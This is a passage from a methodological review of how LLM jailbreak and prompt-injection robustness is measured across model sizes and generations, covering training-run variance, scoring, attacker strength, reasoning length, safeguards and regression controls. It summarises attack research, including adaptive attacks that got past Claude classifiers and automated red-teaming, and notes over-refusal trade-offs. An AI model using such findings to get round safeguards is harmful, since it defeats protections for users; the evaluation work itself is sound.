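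All 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety data. To check whether the findings depended on that data, the researchers replaced it with the same number of examples from other public collections and retrained three of the pre-trained models. The pattern of which prompts worked barely changed. The correlation between copies of one run was 0.178 higher than the correlation between separate runs, compared with a difference of 0.175 for the same models under the original data.

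But changing the safety data also had a large effect. Two copies of one run with different safety data correlated at only 0.558, well below the correlation between separate runs with the same safety data. The average break rate, as measured by the judge, also fell from 49% to 25%, a much larger change than the differences between runs. The true fall may be smaller, because the judge's non-refusal labels were less accurate under the original data. When the researchers checked these labels by hand, 53% were correct across all 25 recipes under the original data, compared with 76% under the new data. So the pre-training run is the main influence on which jailbreaks work, but only while safety training stays the same.

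### How large a gap must be

The spread between runs gives a rough test for a comparison of two sizes. If a researcher pre-trains n models of one size and post-trains each of them m times, the standard error of the average break rate is

SE = √(σ_run² / n + σ_post² / (n · m))

Here the standard deviation is 2.7 points between pre-training runs (σ_run) and 2.1 points between post-training seeds (σ_post). With one model, the standard error (SE) is about 3.4 points. A gap between two sizes contains two such errors, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 4.9 points. If size had no effect, chance would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only one time in 20, so the threshold is 9.5 points.

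The standard errors for up to three runs below come from the study. The last row and all the thresholds follow from the formula.

| Pre-training runs per size | Post-trainings of each | Standard error for one size | Gap needed to exceed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 points | 9.5 points |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 points | 8.1 points |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 points | 5.5 points |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 points | 4.7 points |
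| 12 | 1 | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |

Repeating post-training takes far less compute than repeating pre-training (about 30 processor-hours per model in this study, compared with about 745), but it reduces the error only a little. Post-training one pre-training run four times still leaves a larger error than post-training two runs once each (2.43 points).

The table makes a real gap look easier to detect than it is, for two reasons. First, it assumes the spread between runs is known from 25 recipes. A researcher who had to estimate the spread from three runs per size would need a gap of about 7.8 points instead of 5.5, and one with a single run per size could not estimate it at all. Second, a real gap exactly at the threshold would pass the test only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the effect of size would have to be about 14 points with one run per size, or about 8 points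 with three.

Experiments can apply two kinds of safety training to the same pre-trained model. Only the post-training seed then differs by chance, so the threshold falls to about 5.8 points. Experiments on scale don't have this advantage, because each model size needs its own pre-training run.

The thresholds are for models that break about half the time, so they don't apply directly to models with very low attack success rates. Near 50%, a 9.5-point gap changes the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.5. If chance changes the odds by the same factor in more robust models, the equivalent gap for a model at 1% would be the difference between 1% and about 1.5%, which is smaller than the 0.8-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. But these small models are very different from commercial ones, and the assumption about odds may be wrong.

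### A size comparison with repeated runs

The three averages given earlier come from the study's direct comparison of model sizes. For one data recipe, the researchers took three pre-training runs at each of three sizes and post-trained each run with the same four seeds, making 12 models per size.

| Parameters | Average break rate | Range over 12 models | Correlation between copies of one run | Correlation between runs |
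|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 78.4% | 74.6% to 80.5% | 0.988 | 0.784 |
| 300 million | 70.3% | 63.5% to 77.5% | 0.981 | 0.770 |
| 1 billion | 49.1% | 46.2% to 51.9% | 0.985 | 0.814 |

The 21-point drop between the two larger sizes far exceeds the 4.7-point threshold, and every model with 1 billion parameters broke less often than every smaller one. The 8-point drop between the two smaller sizes also exceeds the threshold, but it is less certain because the models with 300 million parameters varied much more than the largest ones. If most of that variation comes from differences among the three pre-training runs, which extra post-training runs cannot average out, the 8-point drop could be chance.

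Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the advantage of the largest models. Safety training doesn't explain it either, because all 36 models received the same post-training. But each model in the suite was trained on about 100 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were also trained on roughly seven times as much text as the smallest. This difference still counts as scale if scale means computing power, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of extra parameters. The smaller models also came from checkpoints saved shortly before the end of the planned training, and some of their runs had continued past that plan, possibly with different settings at that point.

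Another weakness is that the judge often labeled refusals as compliance. Correcting for this lowers the average break rate of the 150 models from 53% to 28%. The human checks covered only models with 1 billion parameters, so the judge could have been more or less accurate on the smaller ones. The thresholds in points are also based on the judge's uncorrected scores. With the second judging program, the standard error for a single model was 3.0 points instead of 3.4, which would lower the first threshold to 8.4.

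It is not clear whether larger models vary less from run to run. Separate runs agreed somewhat more at 1 billion parameters than at the smaller sizes, but the smallest models failed on so many prompts that there was less variation to correlate. The post-training also left out the reinforcement learning stages that many developers use. It hardly resembles a company's repeated rounds of attack and repair, which could make runs more or less alike. Answering the question at larger sizes would take a lot of computing. Another group pre-trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values, and each run took about 15,000 processor-hours.

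## When capability changes the robustness score itself

Repeated training runs average out random variation, but they cannot correct a score that depends on capability for reasons unrelated to resisting attacks. An attack success rate depends on how strong the attacker is, how long the model reasons, what filters are used with it and how its replies are judged. Any of these factors can make a more capable model score differently from a weaker one, even if both had the same safety training.

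### Weak models that look safe

Some jailbreaks require the model to do something difficult, such as decode a cipher or follow a long set of instructions, before it reaches the harmful question. A weak model may lose track and write something useless without refusing. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that attack success was sometimes lower for smaller models because their replies were incoherent or missed the point.

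Whether a useless reply counts as a successful attack depends on the scoring method. Huang and colleagues collected 330 replies without refusal phrases that GPT-4o mini gave to jailbreak prompts, and labeled by hand whether each one fully answered the original question. Their results imply that 73 did, or 22%. One published scoring method counted 305 of the 330 as successes, or 92%, while another counted about 8%. Their own method, JailMeter, removes the parts of a reply that are irrelevant to the original question and then judges the rest. It agreed with the human labels 97% of the time. But all the labeled replies came from one model, so JailMeter may be less accurate on the garbled output of much weaker models.

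Loose scoring, which counts every reply except a refusal as a success, makes weak models look too easy to attack. Since older models are usually weaker, this exaggerates the improvement between generations. Mitra's judge may have made this kind of error with some of Gemma's replies. Strict scoring, which counts only harm actually delivered, avoids that error but makes weak models look too hard to attack, because a model must be competent to deliver harm.

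In a hypothetical example, an old model and two possible successors each face 100 harmful requests that they refuse when asked plainly. Under attack, 25% of the old model's answers are usable, compared with 90% of the successors' answers.

| | Old model | New model, same safety training | New model, more safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals under attack | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Other replies | 40 | 40 | 20 |
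| Usable harmful answers | 10 | 36 | 18 |
| Attack success, loose scoring | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Attack success, strict scoring | 10% | 36% | 18% |

The first two models refuse equally often, but strict scoring makes the new one look more than three times as easy to attack. The third model answers 20 requests, compared with 40 for the old one, yet it still looks worse under strict scoring, so the chart doesn't show the benefit of the extra safety training.

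Strict scoring multiplies two quantities:

harm delivered = share of requests answered × share of answers that are usable

The product of the two factors is the right measure of how dangerous a model is, but a study comparing models' resistance should report the factors separately.

The second factor is hard to measure directly, because few people can grade instructions for a weapon. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and compared their accuracy with that of the original models. They call the share of accuracy lost the jailbreak tax. The 70-billion-parameter version lost about 90% of its accuracy on grade-school mathematics under an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt, while some other attacks caused almost no loss.

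The evidence conflicts on whether the tax is smaller for more capable models. Nikolić and colleagues found a similar tax for most attacks at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found a large difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on science questions, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. If the two models had started out equally knowledgeable and complied equally often, an attacker would get about 1.4 times as many correct answers from Opus as from Haiku.

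The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which involved ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. They also counted every benchmark question when measuring accuracy, so a refusal would lower a model's score, whereas Nikolić and colleagues counted only the questions that models answered. Strict scoring is therefore likely to favor weak models most when the attacks are hard to follow.

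Loose scoring doesn't fully isolate resistance either, because a model cannot refuse a request it cannot decode. A study can check for this by putting a harmless question inside the same jailbreak, then exclude any attack that one of the models cannot follow.

Howe and colleagues count only requests that the model refused before the attack. This removes a different error, the answers a small model gives even without an attack, but it gives each model its own list of requests. A small model that refuses only about half of harmful questions, as the smallest Qwen2.5 model did, probably has a list of mostly blatant requests, which may also be the easiest to keep refusing under attack. That would make the small model look more robust than it is. Counting only requests that both models refused before the attack gives them the same list.

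### An attacker's strength is relative

Many tests now use one language model to write attacks on another, so the result depends on both. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They used four methods in which the attacking model writes persuasive prompts, on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 tries each. They first trained the attackers to stop refusing, because a model that declines to help with an attack would otherwise look like a weak attacker.

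Panfilov and colleagues report three trends:

- More capable models are better attackers. Average success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.
- Attack success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.
- An attacker's success correlates more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering.

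They fitted a curve to the second trend using log-odds, written logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which turn a percentage into a number with no upper or lower limit. For the typical target, the relation was

logit(attack success) = 1.73 × [logit(A) − logit(T)] − 0.79

where A and T are the attacker's and the target's MMLU-Pro scores. The expression in square brackets is the capability gap. The figures below follow from the formula. The fixed attacker scores 62%, about as high as the strongest in the study.

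| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Attack success, fixed attacker | Attack success, attacker as capable as the target |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 31% |
| 62% | 31% | 31% |
| 75% | 14% | 31% |
| 85% | 5% | 31% |

With these scores, a tester who used the same attacker on four successive models would see attack success fall from 68% to 5%, while a tester whose attacker improved along with the targets would see no change. The first result is correct for an attacker who never gets better tools, but real attackers can use new models too. A fixed attacker therefore makes newer models look more robust than they will be in practice. Replacing the attacker only for the newest target makes that target look less robust, which may be part of why Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in Franco's test.

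The formula is better evidence about attackers than about targets. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each target, so the target's size and safety training stayed the same while the attacker changed. The target's safety training therefore doesn't confound the slope of 1.73. Using that slope to predict what happens as targets improve requires assuming that an increase in the target's capability cancels an equal increase in the attacker's. Among real targets, capability and safety effort tend to rise together, so the original problem of separating their effects remains.

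Four early Llama models were far more robust than their benchmark scores would predict, which shows that safety effort matters. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models refuse too readily and that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had adversarial training. Without these four, the target's capability accounts for 83% of the variation in vulnerability to the strongest attacker. But leaving out the models with the most unusual safety training is bound to make capability look more important.

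Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them, treating a person as an attacker who scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. That score is a weak basis for a forecast. As they acknowledge, people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, while the four automated methods start over with each request. The third trend is another reason for doubt because it suggests that persuasiveness matters more than the technical knowledge that makes up much of a general benchmark.

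A study can reduce the bias by testing every model generation against the same set of weak and strong attackers. If the new model is harder to attack at every attacker strength, the improvement doesn't depend on which attacker the tester chose, but it could still come from either capability or safety training.

### Attacks that developers have already seen

Published jailbreaks become less effective as developers train models on them or write filters to catch them. Testing with old attacks therefore tends to make newer models look more robust than they are against new attacks. Huang and colleagues found lower attack success against newer Llama and GPT models, but this result is hard to interpret because all 11 methods were public. *SoK*'s results on new requests raised a similar suspicion about familiar benchmarks. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks for their leaderboard because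 they expected companies to have patched their models against the exact wording.

Blocking a known attack is a real improvement, but it can be weak evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts. Zhu and colleagues tested the classifiers that protect three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology requests. Most of the fixed jailbreaks almost never got past the classifiers. An automated search that adapted its attack to the classifiers got past them 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Testing only typical fixed attacks would have made the protection look nearly complete.

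Some of the fixed jailbreaks came from Anthropic's own bug bounty program, so the company probably had a chance to block them beforehand. The test also measured only whether the classifiers stopped an exchange, not whether the model gave a harmful answer. Even so, the wide gap between the two kinds of attack is a reason to distrust trends based on fixed attacks alone.

Adapted attacks correct for prior exposure because the attacker searches separately for attacks that work on each model. The attacker needs an equal budget for every model, measured in tries, computing power or hours of expert time, and the choice of unit can change the result, as it did for safety effort. Adapted attacks also depend heavily on the attacker's ability, so they remove the bias from prior exposure but make the previous bias more important.

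Running both fixed and adapted attacks on both generations is more informative than running either kind alone. If the success rate of fixed attacks falls from 40% to 5% between two releases, but that of adapted attacks falls only from 80% to 75%, most of the apparent gain is coverage of known attacks. If both rates fall by a similar factor, the newer model is probably more robust in general.

### Time to reason

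Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often set its length. Older chat models mostly answered without one, so comparing generations may also mean comparing different amounts of reasoning time.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, isolated this factor at OpenAI by changing only how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks. In tasks with a clear right answer, such as a sum accompanied by an attacker's instruction to give a wrong result, the attack success rate usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. Prompt injections hidden in web pages also failed more often.

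Requests for harmful information were an exception. An automated attacker that kept revising its wording succeeded within a few tries, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame this on the scoring more than on the model. The attacker often removed the obvious bad intent from a request, and answering the reworded version might not have broken OpenAI's rules.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at each of the three levels in between. Zaremba and colleagues then replayed successful attacks at the other levels. Replayed attacks succeeded 30% of the time at the second level and 20% at the fourth, although finding a new attack took about as many attempts at both levels. With 80 replayed attacks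 per level, that drop could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if replaying attacks exaggerates improvement.

Later work found that the benefit depends on the task:

- Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 downloadable models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens.
- *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments that the model had to piece together.
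- *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) turned reasoning on and off in an agent facing prompt injections.

| Model | Test | Resisted, least reasoning | Resisted, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Prompt injection | about 35% | about 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain harmful requests | about 70% | about 70% |
| GPT-oss-120b | Harmful requests in fragments | 27% | 80% |
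| Qwen-Flash | Prompt injection in banking tasks | 67% | 34% |

Reasoning seems to help when a model has a stated rule to apply or has to work out what a request really means. Wu and colleagues' prompts included such a rule, telling the models to ignore any instructions in the data. When the harm is plain from the start, more reasoning adds little. The Qwen-Flash result fits least well with the idea that reasoning protects agents. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the injected task but not at noticing the attack.

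Even an apparent gain in robustness may only be a greater tendency to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four downloadable models on harmful and harmless requests, with reasoning on and off. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome either way. With reasoning on, three of the models tended to comply more with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. None got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues could also predict the final decision fairly well from the model's internal activity at the first word of its reasoning, which suggests that reasoning rarely changes these models' decisions.

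For prompt injection, longer reasoning often makes the newer model score as more robust, but it makes some models score as less robust. A study can run each model at several reasoning levels, or switch reasoning off when the older model has none, and report how often each model refuses harmless requests at each setting. Matching the names of the settings is not enough, because one company's "high" may involve less reasoning than another's. Timm and colleagues, for example, first screened their two most robust models at medium and ran the others at higher settings.

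Whether the attacker can read the model's reasoning also matters. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually hide it, while downloadable models show it. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to write something the attacker wants, so a comparison should score the same parts of the output for both models.

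### The model and the system around it

Outsiders normally test a commercial model through a company's service, with whatever protections the company has added. In an extreme case, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks for the general public, and Mythos relaxes some of those restrictions for vetted users. Any difference in robustness between them must come from the surrounding safeguards.

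Those safeguards can be as simple as a system prompt, the instructions a company places before a conversation. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through its programming interface without a system prompt. Two testers could therefore attack the same model and get different results.

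VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. After 200 attempts, attacks had succeeded 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. If a study tested an older model without such safeguards and Opus 4.6 with them, the safeguards alone could account for more than 21 points of the difference.

Models can also get similar scores through different mechanisms. The security vendor Reco gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores in its own test, but Fable 5 returned an empty reply 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Franco also noticed that Fable 5 often returned nothing. Empty replies suggest a block outside the model, though a tester cannot be sure from the reply alone.

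Sometimes the reply does not come from the model under test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes coding tasks on which Fable 5's safeguards passed the work to Opus 4.8. A comparison of the two models would partly compare Opus 4.8 with itself. The article also points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so a score measured with them on may soon be out of date, but turning them off means testing a version the public cannot use.

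If a company has added filters over time, testing its service makes the newer model look more robust than it is on its own. The bias reverses if the company loosens its filters or relies more on the model's own refusals. To compare the models themselves, researchers can run downloadable ones or ask companies to switch the filters off, as the organizers of the competition that tested Claude 4.5 did. To compare what the public faces, they should test both services in the same week and record requests blocked by filters separately from the model's refusals.

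Franco found that Fable 5.1 was easier to attack than Fable 5, but the difference could have come from the newer attacker. Anthropic ran its standard set of harmful requests, without the extra safeguards, on Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters as Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Anthropic did not use Franco's attacks, but the result makes it more likely that at least part of the decline in robustness was in the model itself.

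## Statistical controls across many models

Because outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model at a different size or with less safety training, the alternative is to collect scores for dozens of finished models and try to adjust for the differences between them. The simplest analysis correlates robustness with capability without any adjustment. Better analyses compare each model only with others in its family, or estimate the effects of size and release date together.

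### Correlation with a capability score

Any single benchmark is a noisy measure of capability, so Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined twelve. (The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.) They took the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and reduced them to one number per model by principal component analysis:

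1. They rescaled every benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
2. They found the weights, with squares adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the twelve scores vary as much as possible between models. These weights are the first principal component.
3. They used each model's weighted sum as its capability score.

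Little information gets lost this way, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. If every pair of k benchmarks had the same correlation r, the weights would all be equal and the score would capture this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

With 12 benchmarks and the average correlation of 0.675 that Ren and colleagues report, the share is 70%, close to the actual figure of 71%. Model size is a poor substitute for capability, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 1.10 while the 40-billion-parameter Falcon scored 0.54.

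Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by various safety tests, and correlated the two rankings. They did the same with the computing power used in training, where they could estimate it. A positive correlation means more capable models resisted better.

| Test | What the attacker does | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Asks questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
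| AdvGLUE | Adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Swaps words, using stronger attacks | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses ready-made prompts written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| TAP | Uses prompts that another model wrote and refined | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| GCG | Adds odd text found by automated search | −0.28 | −0.09 |

The first three tests are older and have a correct answer to every question. Capable models do well on them mainly because they are better at the underlying task. Scores on the unaltered questions behind AdvGLUE already correlated with capability at 0.62, so tampering with the questions added almost nothing to the correlation. The models in *Bigger Is Safer* also had to label text correctly, so better task performance may explain part of the trend it found.

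For jailbreaks, the correlation is negative, so the more capable models were somewhat easier to attack. With 26 models, only the TAP correlation is clearly different from zero. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low and conclude that jailbreak tests measure something other than general capability. Their main purpose was to evaluate the tests, and that conclusion is reasonable. The correlations are much weaker evidence about how capability affects robustness, because they don't adjust for safety effort.

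The mix of developers alone could have produced the negative sign. Llama 2 7B had a capability score of −1.86 and belongs to a series that Panfilov and colleagues found unusually hard to attack for its ability. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score Ren and colleagues list, 4.85, and comes from the maker of Mistral-7B, one of the easiest models to attack in *SoK*. A few contrasts like this would make capability look harmful even if it had no effect, just as reversing the effort figures did in the first invented example. Some of the weakest models may also have looked safe only because they could not follow the attack.

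The result also depends on which safety test the analyst picks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that they measure three separate abilities. A single ability accounted for 47% of the variation in scores, and three accounted for 77%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared tests for AI agents on 18 models. In an exploratory analysis, more capable models tended to resist prompt injection better but refuse harmful tasks less. The typical correlation between two of the tests was only 0.22, and the paper does not infer a general safety factor from them. Averaging several tests can therefore hide opposite trends, just as averaging several attacks can.

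### How much a weak correlation can rule out

The most cited evidence that capability and robustness are unrelated comes from a public competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their deployment rules. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies in 44 scenarios, including one where the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to patient records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

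The organizers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. They plotted each model's average attack success against its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The UK AI Security Institute, which sponsored the competition and helped judge it, published a similar plot in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with an R² of 0.097. Davies cites this number when he argues that investment has mattered more than smarter models.

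R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to another accounts for. With only two quantities, it is the square of their correlation, so an R² of 0.097 means a correlation of about 0.31 in size. R² doesn't show the direction, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success, which means the more capable models were somewhat more robust. The paper also argues that individual cases suggest little or no consistent relationship, and the abstract of the published version calls the correlation "minimal".

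How minimal it is depends on the number of models, which neither plot's description gives. The standard method converts a correlation r into a quantity whose margin of error depends only on the number of models n:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.31, z is 0.32. If the plot shows all 22 models from the competition, the standard error is 0.23 and the 95% interval for z runs from −0.13 to 0.77, which converts back to −0.13 to 0.65 for the correlation. If the plot shows the 19 models in the later test, which seems more likely, the interval for the correlation is −0.17 to 0.67.

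These intervals include zero, but also correlations that most researchers would call substantial. The data rule out little beyond a very close link between capability and robustness. An experiment would need about 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.31. The 2026 competition that included the Claude 4.5 models found a correlation of nearly the same size, −0.31 between capability and attack success, among 13 models. The agreement between these two small samples is weak evidence that capability helps a little, though many of the same developers appear in both.

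A large effect can also go with a low R². Suppose that each step of capability cuts attack success by 5 percentage points, and that capability has a standard deviation of one step across the models. Capability then contributes a variance of 5² = 25. If everything else, including safety effort, has a standard deviation of 5 points, R² is 25 / (25 + 25), or 50%. If developers differ more and everything else has a standard deviation of 15 points, R² is 25 / (25 + 225), or 10%, even though the effect of capability is the same. An R² of 0.097 is therefore consistent with Davies's view that other things matter more, but it does not establish that those other things are investment, because the remaining 90% of the variance includes safety effort, luck, the choice of attacks and every other difference between the models.

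Two features of the plot could have shifted the correlation in opposite directions. The first, which could have lowered it, is that GPQA measures only part of capability. Among the 2024 models in *Safetywashing*, GPQA's correlation with the broader capability score was 0.78. If that figure was the same in 2025, and the rest of the GPQA score was unrelated to robustness, a correlation of 0.31 with GPQA would imply a correlation of about 0.40 with capability.

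The choice of attacks has the opposite effect. Models in the competition faced some attacks developed specifically against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, both newer and fairly capable, were only in the later test and faced attacks developed against other models. Unless the average excludes attacks developed against the model being scored, this makes those two look more robust than they would in a fair comparison, and it could explain part of the correlation.

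Zou and colleagues also note that o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable capabilities but substantially different attack success rates. In their second pair, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not correspondingly more robust. These pairs show that capability is not the only influence on robustness, which few people would dispute. The second pair is also the only direct evidence about size in the paper's main text, since companies keep most of these models' sizes secret.

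*PropensityBench* (2025) found an even lower correlation, about 0.10, between safety and capability. It measured safety by how readily agents take dangerous actions, not how well they resist an attacker, and capability by a popular chatbot ranking based on people's votes for the answers they preferred. A model that refuses too much could lose some of those votes, which would lower the correlation.

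### Comparing models within families

Both plots mix models from many developers, which can be badly misleading. In an invented example, one developer's family has models of sizes 1 and 2, and another's has models of sizes 3 and 4, in arbitrary units.

| Family | Size | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60% |
| A | 2 | 65% |
| B | 3 | 20% |
| B | 4 | 25% |

In each family, the larger model is 5 points easier to attack. A line fitted to all four models slopes the other way, at −75 / 5 = −15 points per step of size, by the same calculation as in the first invented example. The line has the wrong sign even though it accounts for 69% of the variation in attack success, far more than in the competition. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

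The pooled slope is an average of two different slopes. One is the slope within families, +5. The other is the slope between the two families' averages, which is −20, because family B is two steps larger and 40 points harder to attack. In this example four-fifths of the variation in size lies between the families, so the pooled slope is

(1/5) · (+5) + (4/5) · (−20) = −15

The usual remedy gives each family its own starting level:

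R = a(family) + b · size + error

This is a family fixed effect. It gives the same result as subtracting the family's average from each model's size and attack success before fitting the line. This removes the 40-point gap between the families, whatever caused it, and b comes out at the correct +5. Bowen and colleagues used this method to study poisoned training data.

The correction uses only differences between models in the same family, so it leaves out families with only one model and all differences between families, even if greater capability caused some of those differences. This excludes most of the data in a typical comparison, which increases the margin of error. An estimate from a few families with two sizes each may be little better than a guess.

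Real data can also show a relationship within model families that disappears when the families are pooled. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave harmful and harmless instructions to 72 models that controlled a simulated hospital robot. The rank correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. Within each family, models that carried out fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones. Across all 72 models the correlation was only −0.10, because differences between developers hid this trade-off.

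Family differences were even more dominant in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025). In the study, 15 models each played 100 characters and answered every question on a standard questionnaire about moral views ten times per character. The paper measures moral robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated answers, so more consistent models score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 108, and the least consistent models, from DeepSeek and Grok, scored about 3.3.

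Family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of this score. With 15 models in six families, family would account for about 5/14, or 36%, on average even if it were unrelated to the score. Family also accounted for 54% of the variation in the paper's other measure, how far a model's views shift from one character to the next, but that was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The 96% is far beyond chance, and the published scores still give about 89% without the two Claude models.

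Costa and colleagues report no effect of size on moral robustness. More exactly, the effect had no consistent direction:

| Family | Smaller version | Score | Larger version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku | 92 | Sonnet | 108 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash Lite | 28 | Flash | 10 |
| GPT-4o | Mini | 12.9 | Full | 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Nano | 12.3 | Full | 14.5 |
| Grok 4 | Fast | 3.3 | Full | 3.3 |
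| Llama 4 | Scout | 4.6 | Maverick | 4.4 |

Six pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect of model size, and the gap in the Gemini pair is large. But no plausible size effect could explain a thirtyfold difference between companies.

Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines moral robustness. That goes further than the data, because models in a family also have similar pre-training data and designs, and they usually run on the same company's service. The service may matter because the score of OpenAI's models fell rapidly as the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. If companies' systems respond differently to the same low temperature, the result would look like a difference between families. The study is good evidence that a behavioral trait can vary with the developer rather than with model size, but it did not test resistance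 to attack, and a model that plays a character consistently is not necessarily hard to jailbreak.

### Separating size from release date

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have publicly known sizes, and developers often release several sizes at once. Size is therefore less closely correlated with release date than it is for flagship models, so a regression can estimate the effects of both together.

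Nakao and Takemoto did this with 45 of their 72 models. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged whether the robot's response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. The 72 models violated them 54% of the time on average. The median violation rate was 24% for proprietary models and 73% for open-weight models.

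Their regression has the form

V = a + b · size + d · date + u(family) + error

V is the violation rate, size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and u(family) is each family's departure from the average. The method, called a mixed-effects model, assumes that these departures come from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width. A very wide curve in effect gives every family its own starting level, as in the fixed-effect method, while a width of zero gives all families the same one.

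| Change of one standard deviation | Effect on violation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Larger size | −10.5 points | −15.4 to −5.5 |
| Later release | −13.0 points | −17.6 to −8.5 |

An average model in this group broke the rules 69% of the time. The regression predicts about 59% for a model one standard deviation larger, 56% for one released one standard deviation later, and 46% for one that is both. The finding also holds when the effect is measured in odds rather than percentage points. In a second regression on the 12,150 individual responses, an increase of one standard deviation in either size or release date cut the odds of a violation roughly in half.

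The estimated width of the family curve was zero. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that size and date therefore explain most of the differences between these families, and that each developer's own training practices explain little. They add that four families are too few to be sure.

That caution deserves more weight than the suggestion. With four families, there are only four departures from which to estimate the spread, and the method returns zero whenever those four look no more scattered than expected by chance. When the estimated family variance is zero, the mixed-effects model is the same as an ordinary regression on the pooled data. It still controls for size and date but no longer for family, so it compares models across families, just as the misleading line through families A and B did.

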